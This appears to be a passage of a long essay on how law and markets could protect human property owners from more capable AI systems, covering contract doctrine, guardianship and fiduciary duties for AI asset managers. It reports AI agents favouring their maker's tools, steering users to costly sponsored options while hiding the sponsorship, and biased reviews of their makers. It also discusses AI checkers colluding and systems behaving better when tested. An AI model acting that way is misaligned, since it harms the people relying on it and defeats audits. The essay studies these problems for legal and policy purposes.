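Suppose that every human is at a special disadvantage in every deal with an AI system, and that courts therefore let humans cancel all such contracts whenever they like. An AI system sells a woman a share for $100. In a year it will be worth $120 or $80, with equal probability. She will keep it if it rises and return it for her $100 if it falls, so the seller loses $20 half the time and never gains. At a price of $110, the seller still loses $10 if the share rises. The seller breaks even at $120, but then the woman can't gain anything, so nobody would sell her investments on these terms.

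She could still buy necessities if the courts made her pay a reasonable price for them, as they do with minors. She might also be able to invest through someone whose signature was binding. She would be much like a rich child, who is safe from bad bargains but needs a trustee to do anything important with her money.

Courts might instead decide that a disadvantage everyone shares is not special. This would fit the Australian doctrine fairly well. In 2003 the High Court of Australia quoted an official statement that in the vast majority of commercial transactions neither party was likely to be at a special disadvantage. Judges can set aside bargains like the Amadios' partly because such cases are unusual. If courts did not apply the doctrine to dealings with AI systems, humans would still have the law of fraud and undue influence, and whatever protection regulators provided, but they would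 have little protection from an honest seller who understood the deal much better than they did.

Requiring the AI system to know about the disadvantage would not help courts decide which contracts to enforce, because every system would know that its human customers were outmatched. The first half of the Canadian test would not help either, since every human would satisfy it. Courts would have to rely on the second half, which is whether the bargain was bad when the parties made it. They could then enforce fair contracts and set aside the rest, so sellers would still have a reason to deal with humans, and humans would have some protection.

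Fairness is hard to judge, because a human judge might be no better at valuing a contract than the woman who signed it. For standard goods, he could look at what AI systems charge one another. Suppose a contract were voidable whenever a human got less than $90 worth of goods for $100, measured by those prices. Someone who spent $50,000 a year and used to get $40,000 worth of goods would now get at least $45,000 worth. If she had $1 million, her annual loss would fall from 1 percent of her wealth to at most half a percent. Sellers would also know the rule in advance, which would address much of Duguid and Marshall's complaint.

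This wouldn't work for a lifetime care contract written for one person, because no AI system would have bought one like it. It also wouldn't stop a seller from persuading her to buy something useless at a fair price. And she would have to notice the problem and sue. A person who lost $40 on each of several hundred purchases would probably never go to court, so a regulator would have to check prices on everyone's behalf.

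If she bargained through an AI agent as good as the seller's, a court might find no inequality. But it would have to compare the two agents, not just ask whether she had one. In Project Deal, users with the weaker agent got worse prices and didn't seem to notice.

Sellers might also gain protection by paying for an independent check of the contract, much as the banks in *Etridge* could rely on a solicitor's confirmation. Sellers would then find more contracts secure enough to be worth offering, but the check would protect humans only if it was better than the perfunctory advice the wives complained about.

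### Guardianship

If a court finds that someone lacks capacity, it may appoint a *guardian* to manage her affairs. This can be very effective against outsiders. A swindler who wins her complete trust still can't get her house if only the guardian can sign the deed. But the guardian can now rob her far more easily than the swindler could, and she may have lost the power to dismiss him or hire a lawyer. The GAO has documented cases of American guardians who took money from the people they were supposed to protect. In the early twentieth century, guardians of Osage Indians in Oklahoma also stole from them. These cases show that the danger is real, but not how common such theft is.

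Even a risky guardian can be better than none. Suppose an owner loses 3 percent of her wealth a year to bad deals. A guardian would prevent these losses but charge 1 percent of her wealth a year. There is also a 1 percent chance each year that he steals everything. Over 50 years, owners without guardians would keep about 22 percent of what they would otherwise have had. Owners with guardians would keep about 37 percent on average, but about two in five of them would end up with nothing.

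A court can reduce the danger by giving the guardian less power. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* criticizes the tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and argues that limited guardianship can give people more freedom while keeping the protection they need. It also suggests that parents, professionals and legal advocates should share decisions rather than leave them to a specially appointed advocate. An owner under a limited guardianship might keep control of her ordinary spending and need approval only to sell property or borrow against it.

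Sharing power among several humans would not help much if all of them were outmatched. A human guardian would be as easy to fool as the woman he was protecting. An AI guardian might be harder to fool, but judges would then have to supervise an agent whose work they might not understand. They already struggle to catch human guardians whose accounts are misleading.

### Supported decision-making

Many disability advocates think guardianship is wrong even when the guardian is honest. The lawyer Steven Schwartz argues that equality for disabled people requires reforming legal rules that perpetuate distinctions between them and everyone else, including rules meant to protect them. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities similarly requires governments that join the convention to recognize that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others,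 including the right to control their own finances. These governments must also give disabled people access to the support they need to use that capacity.

In *supported decision-making*, a helper explains the options and may write to the bank or speak for the person at a meeting, but the person makes the decision. In 2014 the UN committee that oversees the convention said governments should replace guardianship with this kind of support, and it rejected functional tests of capacity as discriminatory. Not all governments agree. Australia and Canada joined the convention on the understanding that someone else may still decide for a person in some cases.

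Critics of the committee's view point to people who can't express any preference, for whom "support" means that the helper decides. A helper can also steer someone who does have preferences, and may be harder to hold responsible than a guardian because the person being helped signs the contract herself. This could be a serious problem with AI helpers. An assistant that chose which facts to tell the widow could get her to sell her house, though legally the decision would be hers alone. If some offers are beyond human understanding, as Brunnermeier fears, she would have to trust the helper or refuse them.

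In *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, Bromwich and Millum (2026) suggest a way to combine consent with protection. They separate two rights that usually go together. The first is the power to exercise one's rights, for example by agreeing to a medical procedure or giving away a possession. The second is a claim against people who interfere with one's decisions for one's own good. They think the first requires only the capacity to value things, while the second requires the greater capacity to be responsible for one's actions.

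Bromwich and Millum give the example of Medhi, a man with moderate dementia who has given blood for years. He still understands what that involves and wants to continue, but he can't remember the difference between giving blood and giving plasma long enough to compare them. Under a standard test of decision-making ability, he could not consent to either. Bromwich and Millum find that absurd, but they don't think he should decide alone whether to join a risky drug trial that he wrongly believes will cure his leukemia. On their account, he can have the power to consent while others remain entitled to protect him from his own choices.

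For property, this suggests requiring two signatures on a major sale, so that neither the owner nor her helper could sell her house without the other's agreement. If a swindler had a 10 percent chance of persuading her and a 5 percent chance of persuading the helper, and the two chances were independent, he would have a 0.5 percent chance of persuading both. The chances would not be independent if the same AI companion advised both the owner and the helper.

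Healthy owners are responsible for their actions, so on Bromwich and Millum's account they would keep their claim against interference even if AI systems far outmatched them. Nobody could impose a second signature on them just because a machine was a better judge. But they could choose to require one themselves while they were calm and had no offer in front of them. That requirement would protect them only if they could not cancel it as soon as someone made a tempting offer.

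## Duties of loyalty and care for AI asset managers

An owner who lets someone else manage her property usually can't judge that person's honesty or skill. If she could reliably tell good investments from bad ones, she would hardly need a manager. She also can't write a contract that lists every way he might cheat her. The law therefore makes him a fiduciary, whose duties apply even in situations the contract doesn't mention.

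Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an agent you send to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. He finds them for $9,000, bills you for $10,000 and keeps the difference. You got what you asked for at the price you expected, but he has breached his duty of loyalty, because the benefit of the bargain belonged to you. A shopkeeper could have kept the $1,000, because he is only a counterparty.

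### Giving up the profit

The classic English case on loyalty is *Keech v. Sandford* (1726). Sandford was the trustee of a child who had inherited the lease of a market near London. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for a child, so Sandford took the new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor made Sandford hand over the lease and the profits, though he admitted that this might seem hard, since anyone else could have taken the lease. He thought few children would get their leases renewed if trustees could keep the ones that landlords refused to renew for children.

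*Boardman v. Phipps* (1967) is harsher still. Boardman was the solicitor to a family trust that owned shares in a badly run textile company. He and a member of the family used information gained while acting for the trust to buy most of the other shares with their own money. They turned the company around, and the trust made a large profit on its shares too. The House of Lords accepted that both men had acted honestly, but ruled three to two that they had to give up their profits, minus a generous payment for their work.

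The cases illustrate two rules. Under the *no-conflict rule*, a fiduciary may not act where his own interests could conflict with his duty. Under the *no-profit rule*, he may not profit from his position. The client can permit either, but only if he first tells her everything that matters. If he breaks either rule, she can make him hand over what he gained, even if she lost nothing.

Neither rule requires a judge to decide what the fiduciary intended. This could be very useful with AI systems, because how to establish what such a system "knows" is still an open scientific question, as Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents*.

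However, having to give up gains is a weak deterrent when clients rarely discover the breach. Suppose a manager secretly makes $20,000 on each of ten deals, and his clients find out about two. He hands over $40,000 and keeps $160,000. To make cheating unprofitable, a court or regulator would have to take more than five times the profit on each deal it discovered, or discover far more of them.

### The prudent investor rule

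The duty of care is harder to enforce because a court has to judge the decision itself. Most American states apply the *prudent investor rule*, which requires a trustee to invest as a prudent investor would, given the purposes of the trust and the needs of the people it supports. Courts consider the whole portfolio instead of each investment separately, and they judge a decision by what the trustee could have known when he made it. A trustee who spread the money sensibly before a crash is therefore usually not liable for the losses, but one who put everything into a single company may have to repay the loss if the company fails.

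Judges can fairly easily check some of what the prudent investor rule requires. They can count how many companies a trustee invested in, compare his fees with other people's, and see whether he asked when the client would need her money. But the rule bans no type of investment outright, and it lets a trustee hold a concentrated portfolio if special circumstances justify it. Suppose an AI manager puts 40 percent of a woman's savings into one company and produces a 10,000-page explanation. A judge who can't follow the explanation must trust it, reject it for being too difficult, or ask another AI system to assess it.

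Human trustees often defend themselves by showing that they did their research and took advice. An AI manager could produce flawless paperwork for any decision, so the paperwork would be much weaker evidence of care. The duty of care also requires a trustee with special skills to use them. An AI manager would breach this duty by investing only as well as a competent human, but a human judge would find it very hard to tell that the system could have done better.

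Even experts may disagree about whether advice is careless. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models choose investments mainly by how much risk clients say they are willing to take, and give little weight to how much they can afford to lose. A salaried 30-year-old and a 75-year-old living on her savings could therefore get much the same portfolio if both said they were willing to take large risks. Letting the models search the web helped somewhat. An earlier study found the same pattern in other models but described it as broadly appropriate. A court would have to settle this disagreement before it could call the advice negligent.

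Kolt argues that the harm AI agents do often comes from incompetence rather than self-interest. An agent may fail at a task unlike those in its training. If that remains true of AI managers, the duty of loyalty, which is easier to enforce than the duty of care, will miss much of the harm. Kolt also doubts that human monitoring can fill the gap, since people would be checking systems built to outperform them. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they might fail in the same ways.

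### A warehouse and a vote

Suppose a company builds and runs an AI system that manages a woman's $1 million. Without asking her, the system buys a $100,000 stake in a warehouse from another company that the system's maker owns. Similar stakes have sold for between $90,000 and $110,000, so the price looks fair.

She would probably lose a suit for lack of care, because a prudent manager might well have paid that price. In a suit for disloyalty, the court would only need to know who owned the seller, where her money went, and whether she gave informed consent. It could let her return the stake and get her $100,000 back, even if a recession had since lowered the warehouse's value. If the maker's company had bought the stake for $80,000 while the system was already managing her money, she could instead keep the stake and claim the $20,000 profit.

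The judge can do all this without working out what the warehouse is worth. A ban on self-dealing could therefore still work against a manager far more intelligent than any judge, as long as people could still read the bank records and company registers. Lange (2026) describes the same feature of fiduciary law in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture she profits from has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds, because a conflict of interest affected her decision.

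Capable managers could make the money harder to trace. For example, three makers might agree that each one's system will buy from a company owned by the next, so that no client's money goes to the maker of her own manager. A court would then have to find the agreement or notice the pattern across many clients' accounts.

Now suppose that when two companies look equally promising, the system invests in the one that uses its maker's software. It also votes the woman's shares for directors who favor the maker. The maker gains customers and influence, but the system never buys anything from the maker or the maker's friends, and no payment goes from her account to the maker's.

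This may still be a breach, since American agency law, as Kolt summarizes it, forbids an agent to use the principal's property for his own purposes or a third party's. But to win, she would have to show why the system chose as it did, and it could give a respectable reason for every choice. The court also could not easily make the maker give up its gain, since nobody knows what her votes were worth. If the system's favoritism cost her half a percent of her wealth a year, she would have 22 percent less after 50 years, and she might never notice the loss among ordinary market swings.

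Something similar already happens when AI agents write software. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 25 programming tasks that required them to call on an AI model. When free to choose, Claude Code picked Anthropic's tools more than 80 percent of the time, and Codex nearly always picked OpenAI's. In another 30 scenarios, such as certifying an election or arbitrating a contract, the agents had to appoint AI models as judges. When free to choose, each almost always appointed its own maker's model.

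Codex often changed its choice when told that a rival was better. Claude Code did not, so Free Systems gave the same tasks to its underlying model without the Claude Code software.

| What the model did | In Claude Code | Without Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Anthropic's tools, with no advice | Over 80% | 22% |
| Chose Anthropic's tools, told OpenAI's were better | 88% | 16% |
| Appointed itself judge, told a rival was better | 92% | 7% |

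In the tool-choosing tasks, the difference seems to come from a short description in Claude Code of when to use Anthropic's tools. The description didn't include an instruction to prefer them, but the model treated it as a reason to. The experiment doesn't show that any users were worse off. The claims that OpenAI's tools were better were invented, and Claude had noticed that they seemed designed to push it toward OpenAI. Many users of an Anthropic product might also expect it to use Anthropic's tools. But they would have learned little about where the preference came from by asking the agent to justify one choice.

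The experiment suggests a way to enforce loyalty when there is no money to trace. A court could not make Sandford decide again about the market lease with his own interests removed, but it could rerun thousands of an AI manager's decisions after changing which companies were connected with the maker. If the system's choices changed, that would be strong evidence of bias, and the judge would not have to decide which investments were best. The maker would have to preserve the exact version of the system that managed the woman's money, along with the software around it. The test would fail if the system recognized the companies despite their new names, or detected that it was being tested and behaved better.

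### Advisers with a sponsor

AI advisers can be disloyal after only a mild hint from the company that deploys them. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as booking assistants for a travel site. The site's instructions suggested that the models favor certain sponsoring airlines but did not require it. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

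Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to customers who seemed well off 64 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for those who seemed poor. The assistants also tended not to disclose the sponsorship. In a test where customers had asked for a different airline, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose it 89 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98 percent.

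Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these experiments on ten models that anyone can download and two older ones from OpenAI. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. On average, the ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time, and 1 percent of the time when the customer first asked for a neutral table comparing the options. At the midpoint prices, a customer who always followed the advice would overpay by an average of about $350 per booking without the table and less than $8 with it.

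A comparison table would help an investor less, because it can't list next year's returns. It could still show her the fees and which investments are connected with the adviser's owner.

Some of the advice could harm customers more than overpaying would. When the models had instructions to promote payday lenders and a customer described being in financial trouble, the two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted any mention of a lender as promotion, but after reading 30 replies they concluded that this measure was rarely wrong. In Wu and colleagues' version of the test, a newer model, GPT-5.1, recommended predatory loans 71 percent of the time.

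A company could also influence a recommendation before the adviser makes it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) considers a shopping platform that wants to sell one product and asks customers mainly about the feature on which that product does best. Suppose an investment platform wants to sell a fund with low year-to-year swings and high fees. It asks clients how much they dislike swings, but not how much they mind fees. A separate AI adviser, unaware of the platform's interests, could then honestly recommend the fund. An audit of the adviser would find nothing wrong, so the auditor would have to look at who chose the questions.

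None of these experiments involved an AI system managing somebody's real investments. They measure how models respond to instructions from a conflicted company, not whether an AI manager would develop disloyal aims of its own. Such instructions are still the more immediate risk for an owner, because companies already have commercial reasons to give them.

### Who owes the duty

An owner whose AI manager cheats her needs someone to sue. Suing the system is pointless today because it is not a legal person and has no money. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) therefore propose placing the duty on both the company that develops the underlying model and the company that offers the agent to users.

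If AI systems could own property, as Assadi proposes, a disloyal AI manager could at least pay compensation. But Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that a program designed to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Owning property might give AI systems a reason to respect human property in general, but also give an AI manager a reason to cheat its client.

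Scholars who agree that companies should be responsible disagree about where the duty comes from. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that it comes from design, so a company that makes a conversational agent seem like an attentive human adviser should take on an adviser's responsibilities. This argument covers a companion that talks to a widow every evening, but it might not cover a program that silently manages her shares and has no personality.

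Lange argues that the duty arises when a company undertakes to act in the user's interest, which it can do through the way it designs a system, and the user relies on it. He places the duty on whoever controls the relevant decisions. A brokerage that licensed a model and secretly told it to favor certain funds would be in breach, but if the developer had trained the model to favor those funds, the developer would be. Companies that share control share the duties. Lange's approach suits asset managers better than Erickson's test does, although he leaves open who would be responsible for a model that users download and run themselves.

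Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that American courts would reach this result on their own, because an agency relationship traditionally requires the principal to directly control the agent, and a customer doesn't control the company behind her AI agent. They therefore want Congress to create the duty by statute. It would apply only to tasks the user had delegated, and would begin in fields such as finance and healthcare. Lange's argument is mainly about how companies should organize themselves, so an owner who had lost money could rely on it only if judges or lawmakers adopted it.

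Proposals also differ on what a loyal company must do. Riedl and Desai want developers to train AI agents to be loyal, much as they already train them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Lange thinks the conflict of interest can remain even if the agents behave better, because a company that profits from disloyalty still makes every later decision about the system. He would separate the staff who pursue revenue from those who decide how the system treats users, and have outsiders review the training. Erickson would let a company disclose a conflict, eliminate it, or refuse to advise. Lange is stricter and would have the company end the activity unless it eliminates the conflict or stops it from influencing decisions.

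Disclosure alone would do little for an owner who can't judge investments. She might learn that her manager earns commissions but not which better investments it passed over. The manager might also persuade her to agree to the conflict, and then the ban on self-dealing would no longer protect her. Claude Code's behavior suggests that companies need both training and reorganization. Separating Anthropic's sales staff from its engineers might not have prevented a preference that came from an innocent-looking description, but testing the finished product revealed it. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) likewise recommends auditing whether an AI planner's recommendations favor its provider over its clients.

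Companies may reply that their systems are too complex for them to guarantee loyalty. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* answers that this would be a reason not to deploy the systems, rather than a reason to leave them unregulated. That answer is strong for a manager with full control of someone's savings, but weaker for one that only rebalances an index portfolio, because the company could promise to follow a few simple rules and let anyone check that it had.

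### Serving several masters

Most AI agents take instructions from more than one party. Riedl and Desai describe a user who asks an agent to buy something for under $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, and pays $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user stays within his budget and may never hear of the cheaper offer. They note that a February 2025 OpenAI document on how its models should behave put the deploying platform's instructions above the user's. That ranking makes sense when an agent works for a shop, but it is disloyal if the agent is supposed to be shopping for the customer.

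Riedl and Desai would apply the same standard when the agent's motives are admirable. If it bought the user a more expensive phonograph because the seller opposed animal cruelty, it would still have put other values ahead of the user's. They would make an exception only when serving the user meant breaking the law. But Kolt thinks single-minded loyalty is the wrong goal, because an agent that pursues only its user's interests may harm everyone else, for example by buying goods whose production severely damages the environment.

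Kolt's worry is reasonable, but a broader loyalty would make an asset manager much harder to hold to account. If it could give up a client's returns for the good of society, it would have an excuse for any poor result. A court would then have to judge both the investment and the social benefit. Pollution laws can restrain managers without weakening their loyalty to clients, and a client who wants to avoid certain industries can say so in advance.

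Clients' interests can also conflict. Suppose 1,000 clients of the same AI manager need to sell shares in a small company, and the price falls from $10 to $9 as they sell. Those whose shares sell first get the best price. Kolt notes that trustees may have to treat several beneficiaries impartially. The manager could do this simply by paying every client the average price, and a regulator could check this from the trading records.

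Impartiality is harder when two clients are on opposite sides of a deal. If the same system acts for a woman who would sell her bicycle for as little as $40 and a man who would pay up to $60, it can't get the best price for both. A human agent in this position would need the consent of both clients. Two copies of the system could bargain instead, if neither had access to the other client's limit.

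The company behind the system also has shareholders. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, who warn that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction". Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that healthcare and financial companies already balance duties to patients and clients against duties to shareholders. That balance would be much harder to keep if a few AI companies made most of the managers and owned stakes in much of the economy. Nearly every investment would then involve a conflict, so banning all such investments would leave managers with little to buy. One solution would be to let a manager hold companies connected with its maker only in the proportions of a standard index, which would leave it no discretion to abuse.

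### Rules on automated advice

Firms that manage investments with software generally have the same duties as firms that employ people to do it. In the United States, an investment adviser is a fiduciary under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, whether a person or a program picks the shares. The adviser can usually satisfy the duty of loyalty by fully disclosing a conflict and getting the client's informed consent. Brokers have a separate duty to recommend what is in a retail customer's best interest. European Union law makes the investment firm responsible for checking that advice suits the client, and automating the advice does not reduce that responsibility. Britain's suitability rules and Consumer Duty also apply to automated advice.

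The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, has already enforced these duties against one large automated adviser. In 2022, three companies in the Charles Schwab group agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges. Schwab's program charged no advisory fee but kept part of each client's portfolio in cash. A Schwab bank lent the cash out and kept most of the interest. According to the SEC, Schwab did not tell clients that its own analysis showed that holding so much cash would leave them with less money under most market conditions. The companies neither admitted nor denied the charges. The SEC could bring this case without deciding which shares the program should have bought, because it could see where the cash went and who earned interest on it.

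In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that went beyond disclosure. It was meant to stop advisers and brokers from using AI and similar technologies to influence investors for the firm's benefit and to the investor's detriment, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralize such conflicts, much as Lange recommends. The SEC withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025, along with 13 others. On its page for *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), the SEC states that it does not intend to issue a final rule and would have to issue a new proposal to pursue one.

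Existing duties also leave gaps around general-purpose assistants, whose makers may not count as investment advisers even when people ask the assistants how to invest. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would require providers of AI agents to register with the FTC and forbid agents to benefit the provider at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft in August, when Genasci Smith and colleagues described it. They think a right to sue would not be enough by itself, because users rarely notice that an agent has steered them badly, and each usually loses too little to justify a lawsuit. They also want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC, including ones that cost users money.

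## Relying on advisers one cannot evaluate

A child who inherits a fortune can keep it without understanding her investments, as long as her trustee is honest and competent. Humans might likewise keep their wealth among far more capable AI systems if they could hire one that was as clever as the others and loyal to them. This is the best answer to the fear of a wealth drain, and it is what the defender of property rights on LessWrong had in mind when predicting "guardian angel" AI systems for everyone.

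The answer assumes that capable and loyal advisers exist, that owners can recognize them, that everyone can afford one, and that the benefit of the advice reaches the client. The experiments with sponsored flights suggest that many current assistants will favor whoever writes their instructions. Even if some companies do build loyal advisers, owners will still have to tell them from the disloyal ones.

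### Goods the buyer can't judge

A car owner may never find out whether his mechanic needed to replace the gearbox. Economists call such services *credence goods*, because the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often can't tell even afterwards whether he got it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were.

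Their model shows when customers are safe. Suppose a woman's car won't start, and a working car is worth $1,000 to her. The fault is equally likely to be small, which costs a mechanic $200 to repair, or big, which costs him $600. The big repair also cures a small fault. If she can neither check his work nor make him pay when it fails, he will always do the small repair and charge for the big one. This fixes her car half the time, so the visit is worth $500 on average. Competition pushes the price down to $200, leaving her with an average gain of $300. If he always made the right repair and charged only what it cost him, she would gain $600 on average. If a working car were worth less than $400 to her, she wouldn't go to a mechanic at all, and the market would disappear.

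*Liability* in this model means the mechanic has to fix the fault. He can then charge $400 for any repair, and he won't do more than necessary, because extra work costs him money. *Verifiability* means the customer can see which repair he did, though not whether she needed it. He can no longer charge for work he didn't do, but he will do whichever repair earns him more. If he makes $50 on a small repair and $300 on a big one, she will get a big one. If he makes $50 on either, he has no reason to lie, so customers who understand this will go only to mechanics with equal markups.

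Liability works poorly for investment advice because a good portfolio can lose money and a bad one can make it. It suits tasks with a clear result, such as filing a tax return, where the adviser can promise to pay any penalty. Verifiability is more useful to an investor. She can see what her adviser bought, and if it earns the same fee whatever it buys, it has no reason to prefer one fund to another. A secret commission would give it a reason. Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that it is a very strong assumption that customers know experts' costs.

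Separating diagnosis from sale removes the temptation more directly. A doctor who doesn't sell medicines doesn't profit from prescribing them, and an owner could likewise take investment advice from one company and buy from another. The separation is harder when the expert learns what the customer needs while doing the work, as a surgeon may. An AI system that has spent a month negotiating a contract may be the only adviser able to tell the owner whether to sign it.

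A second opinion helps when diagnosis is cheap compared with treatment, because a mechanic who invents a big fault then risks losing the job to a rival. Consulting another human expert can be expensive, but a second AI system could read the same documents for very little money.

### Taxis in Athens

It is hard to prove that a mechanic cheated, because he may have been incompetent or too cautious. Taxi rides are easier to check. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas 2013) describes an experiment in which five researchers, working in groups of three, took 348 rides on 16 routes in Athens. One named his destination in Greek. Another added, also in Greek, that he didn't know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested that he didn't know the Greek fare system either.

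Drivers took the two strangers on detours about twice as long as the local's. They overcharged about one in five English speakers, compared with about one in twenty of the other passengers. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011), an early report on the first 174 rides, used small GPS recorders to measure the detours, which averaged 1 kilometer in a ride of 12.9 kilometers.

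Most drivers were honest, even with passengers who could not have caught them. That is encouraging, but this honesty depended on the drivers' consciences. Those who cheated mainly did so in the way their particular passenger seemed unable to detect. Balafoutas suggests that passengers use a navigation system to check the route. An owner could similarly use a second AI adviser to check the first, provided that the same company hadn't made both.

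### When both sides use AI

Clever clients can be cheated too. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), copies of GPT-5.1 played four experts and four clients in a market much like the mechanic's. When they met only once, and experts were not liable for their work and clients could not verify it, experts given no goal always planned to cheat, and their clients stayed away. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and the clients came back, but the experts kept cheating. The clients looked at prices and ignored what an expert could gain by lying.

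Reputation did not reliably help. When experts were told to maximize their own earnings and clients could recognize them from earlier rounds, the four clients together made $55, compared with about $102 if they had never hired anyone. Verifiability made little difference, but with liability every client entered the one-round market. Telling the experts to care about fairness or about both sides' total earnings nearly eliminated the worst cheating.

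This suggests that owners should look for advisers with the right goals, if they can find out what those goals are. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, let human experts choose an objective for an AI system that would act for them. When human clients could see the objective, they favored systems told to maximize both sides' total earnings, and the market became much more efficient. The improvement disappeared when the objective was hidden. The researchers guaranteed that the disclosed objective was the real one, but an actual company could publish a loyal objective and train its system on another.

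### A second adviser

Suppose one AI adviser recommends a deal and another checks it, and each has a 10 percent chance of being disloyal. If the two chances are independent, both advisers are disloyal only 1 percent of the time. But if the same company made both, and any disloyalty comes from the company, both are disloyal close to 10 percent of the time, so the second opinion adds almost no protection.

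For cases in between, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. If each fails with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

probability that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 10 percent, this is 1 percent plus ρ times 9 percent. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 downloadable models judge whether claims were true. In one set of tests, which read the models' internal activity, mistakes had a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. The table uses these correlations for the two advisers, although disloyalty may not follow the same pattern as factual mistakes.

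| Correlation between the advisers' failures | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 3.3% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 4.2% |
| 1 (always fail together) | 10.0% |

Choosing a checker from another family therefore helps only a little. Halving each adviser's chance of failure would help more, cutting the risk from 4.2 percent to 2.0 percent even within one family. Adding more checkers may also help little. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

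Models can share a bias toward their maker as well as a blind spot. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 news stories that reflected badly on those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were less critical of their own makers than of other companies, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of this. The bias was too subtle to notice in ordinary use. If an owner consulted two models from one of the first four companies, both might lean toward buying its shares, and the owner would take their agreement for confirmation.

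Hiring advisers from different makers doesn't help if they take instructions from the same platform, since models from several makers promoted payday lenders when Maier and colleagues instructed them to. An owner would have to get her second opinion from an adviser that the platform doesn't instruct.

The advisers could also collude. Suppose a disloyal adviser can offer the checker a share of the profit, and one in five otherwise loyal checkers accepts. Even if the two advisers are independent in every other way, the chance that both fail her rises from 1 percent to 2.8 percent (0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2)). They may not need an explicit deal, since two companies that check each other's recommendations every day could both learn that approving everything is good for business.

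An owner can make collusion harder by not telling the checker whose recommendation it is checking, and by paying it for each fault it finds. But a checker paid for faults may invent them, and then she would again have to judge between experts. She can avoid that by refusing any deal on which the adviser and the checker disagree. If the two are independent, exactly one is disloyal 18 percent of the time, so she might miss many good deals. But she would lose little of what she already has, as long as doing nothing is safe.

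### Equal advice for everyone

Even if owners could find good advisers, some might get much better ones than others. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses an essay from the blog No Set Gauge that expects AI to take over all work and give everyone roughly equally good investment advice. Everyone would then earn the same return, and the distribution of wealth would stay approximately fixed. Alexander notes that differences in saving could still create large gaps. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million, while a friend who spent it all would have only the next payment.

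People may get unequal advice even from the same system. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) collected requests for financial advice from about 1,000 Americans, gave them to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen to people who followed its answers for life. Average wealth at 60 was around 5 percent higher when the requests came from men, from people who knew more about finance, or from people who had already used AI for financial guidance.

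GPT-5.2 recommended that women hold less in diversified share funds than men. About two thirds of that difference came from what men and women wrote. The rest appeared when the researchers changed only the stated sex on otherwise identical requests. Some of the extra wealth from holding more shares is a reward for taking more risk, so the people with less were not necessarily badly advised. Following the advice would also have moved most respondents closer to standard financial guidance. The wealth gap of 5 percent by age 60 is small compared with the 39 percent lost to a drain of 1 percent a year over 50 years.

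Cost could matter more. A fee of $2,000 a year is 0.2 percent of $1 million but 4 percent of $50,000, so a poorer owner may choose a free adviser that makes money another way. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many automated investment services make money from their own affiliated funds or, as Schwab did, from clients' cash.

The essay's assumption is also only about how humans compare with one another. If AI owners had better advisers than any human could get, humans might all earn equal returns and still fall behind the AI owners, perhaps without noticing, like the people with weaker agents in Project Deal. To avoid a drain on her wealth, an owner needs an adviser good enough to deal with her counterparties, regardless of how it compares with other humans' advisers.

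### Who keeps the gains

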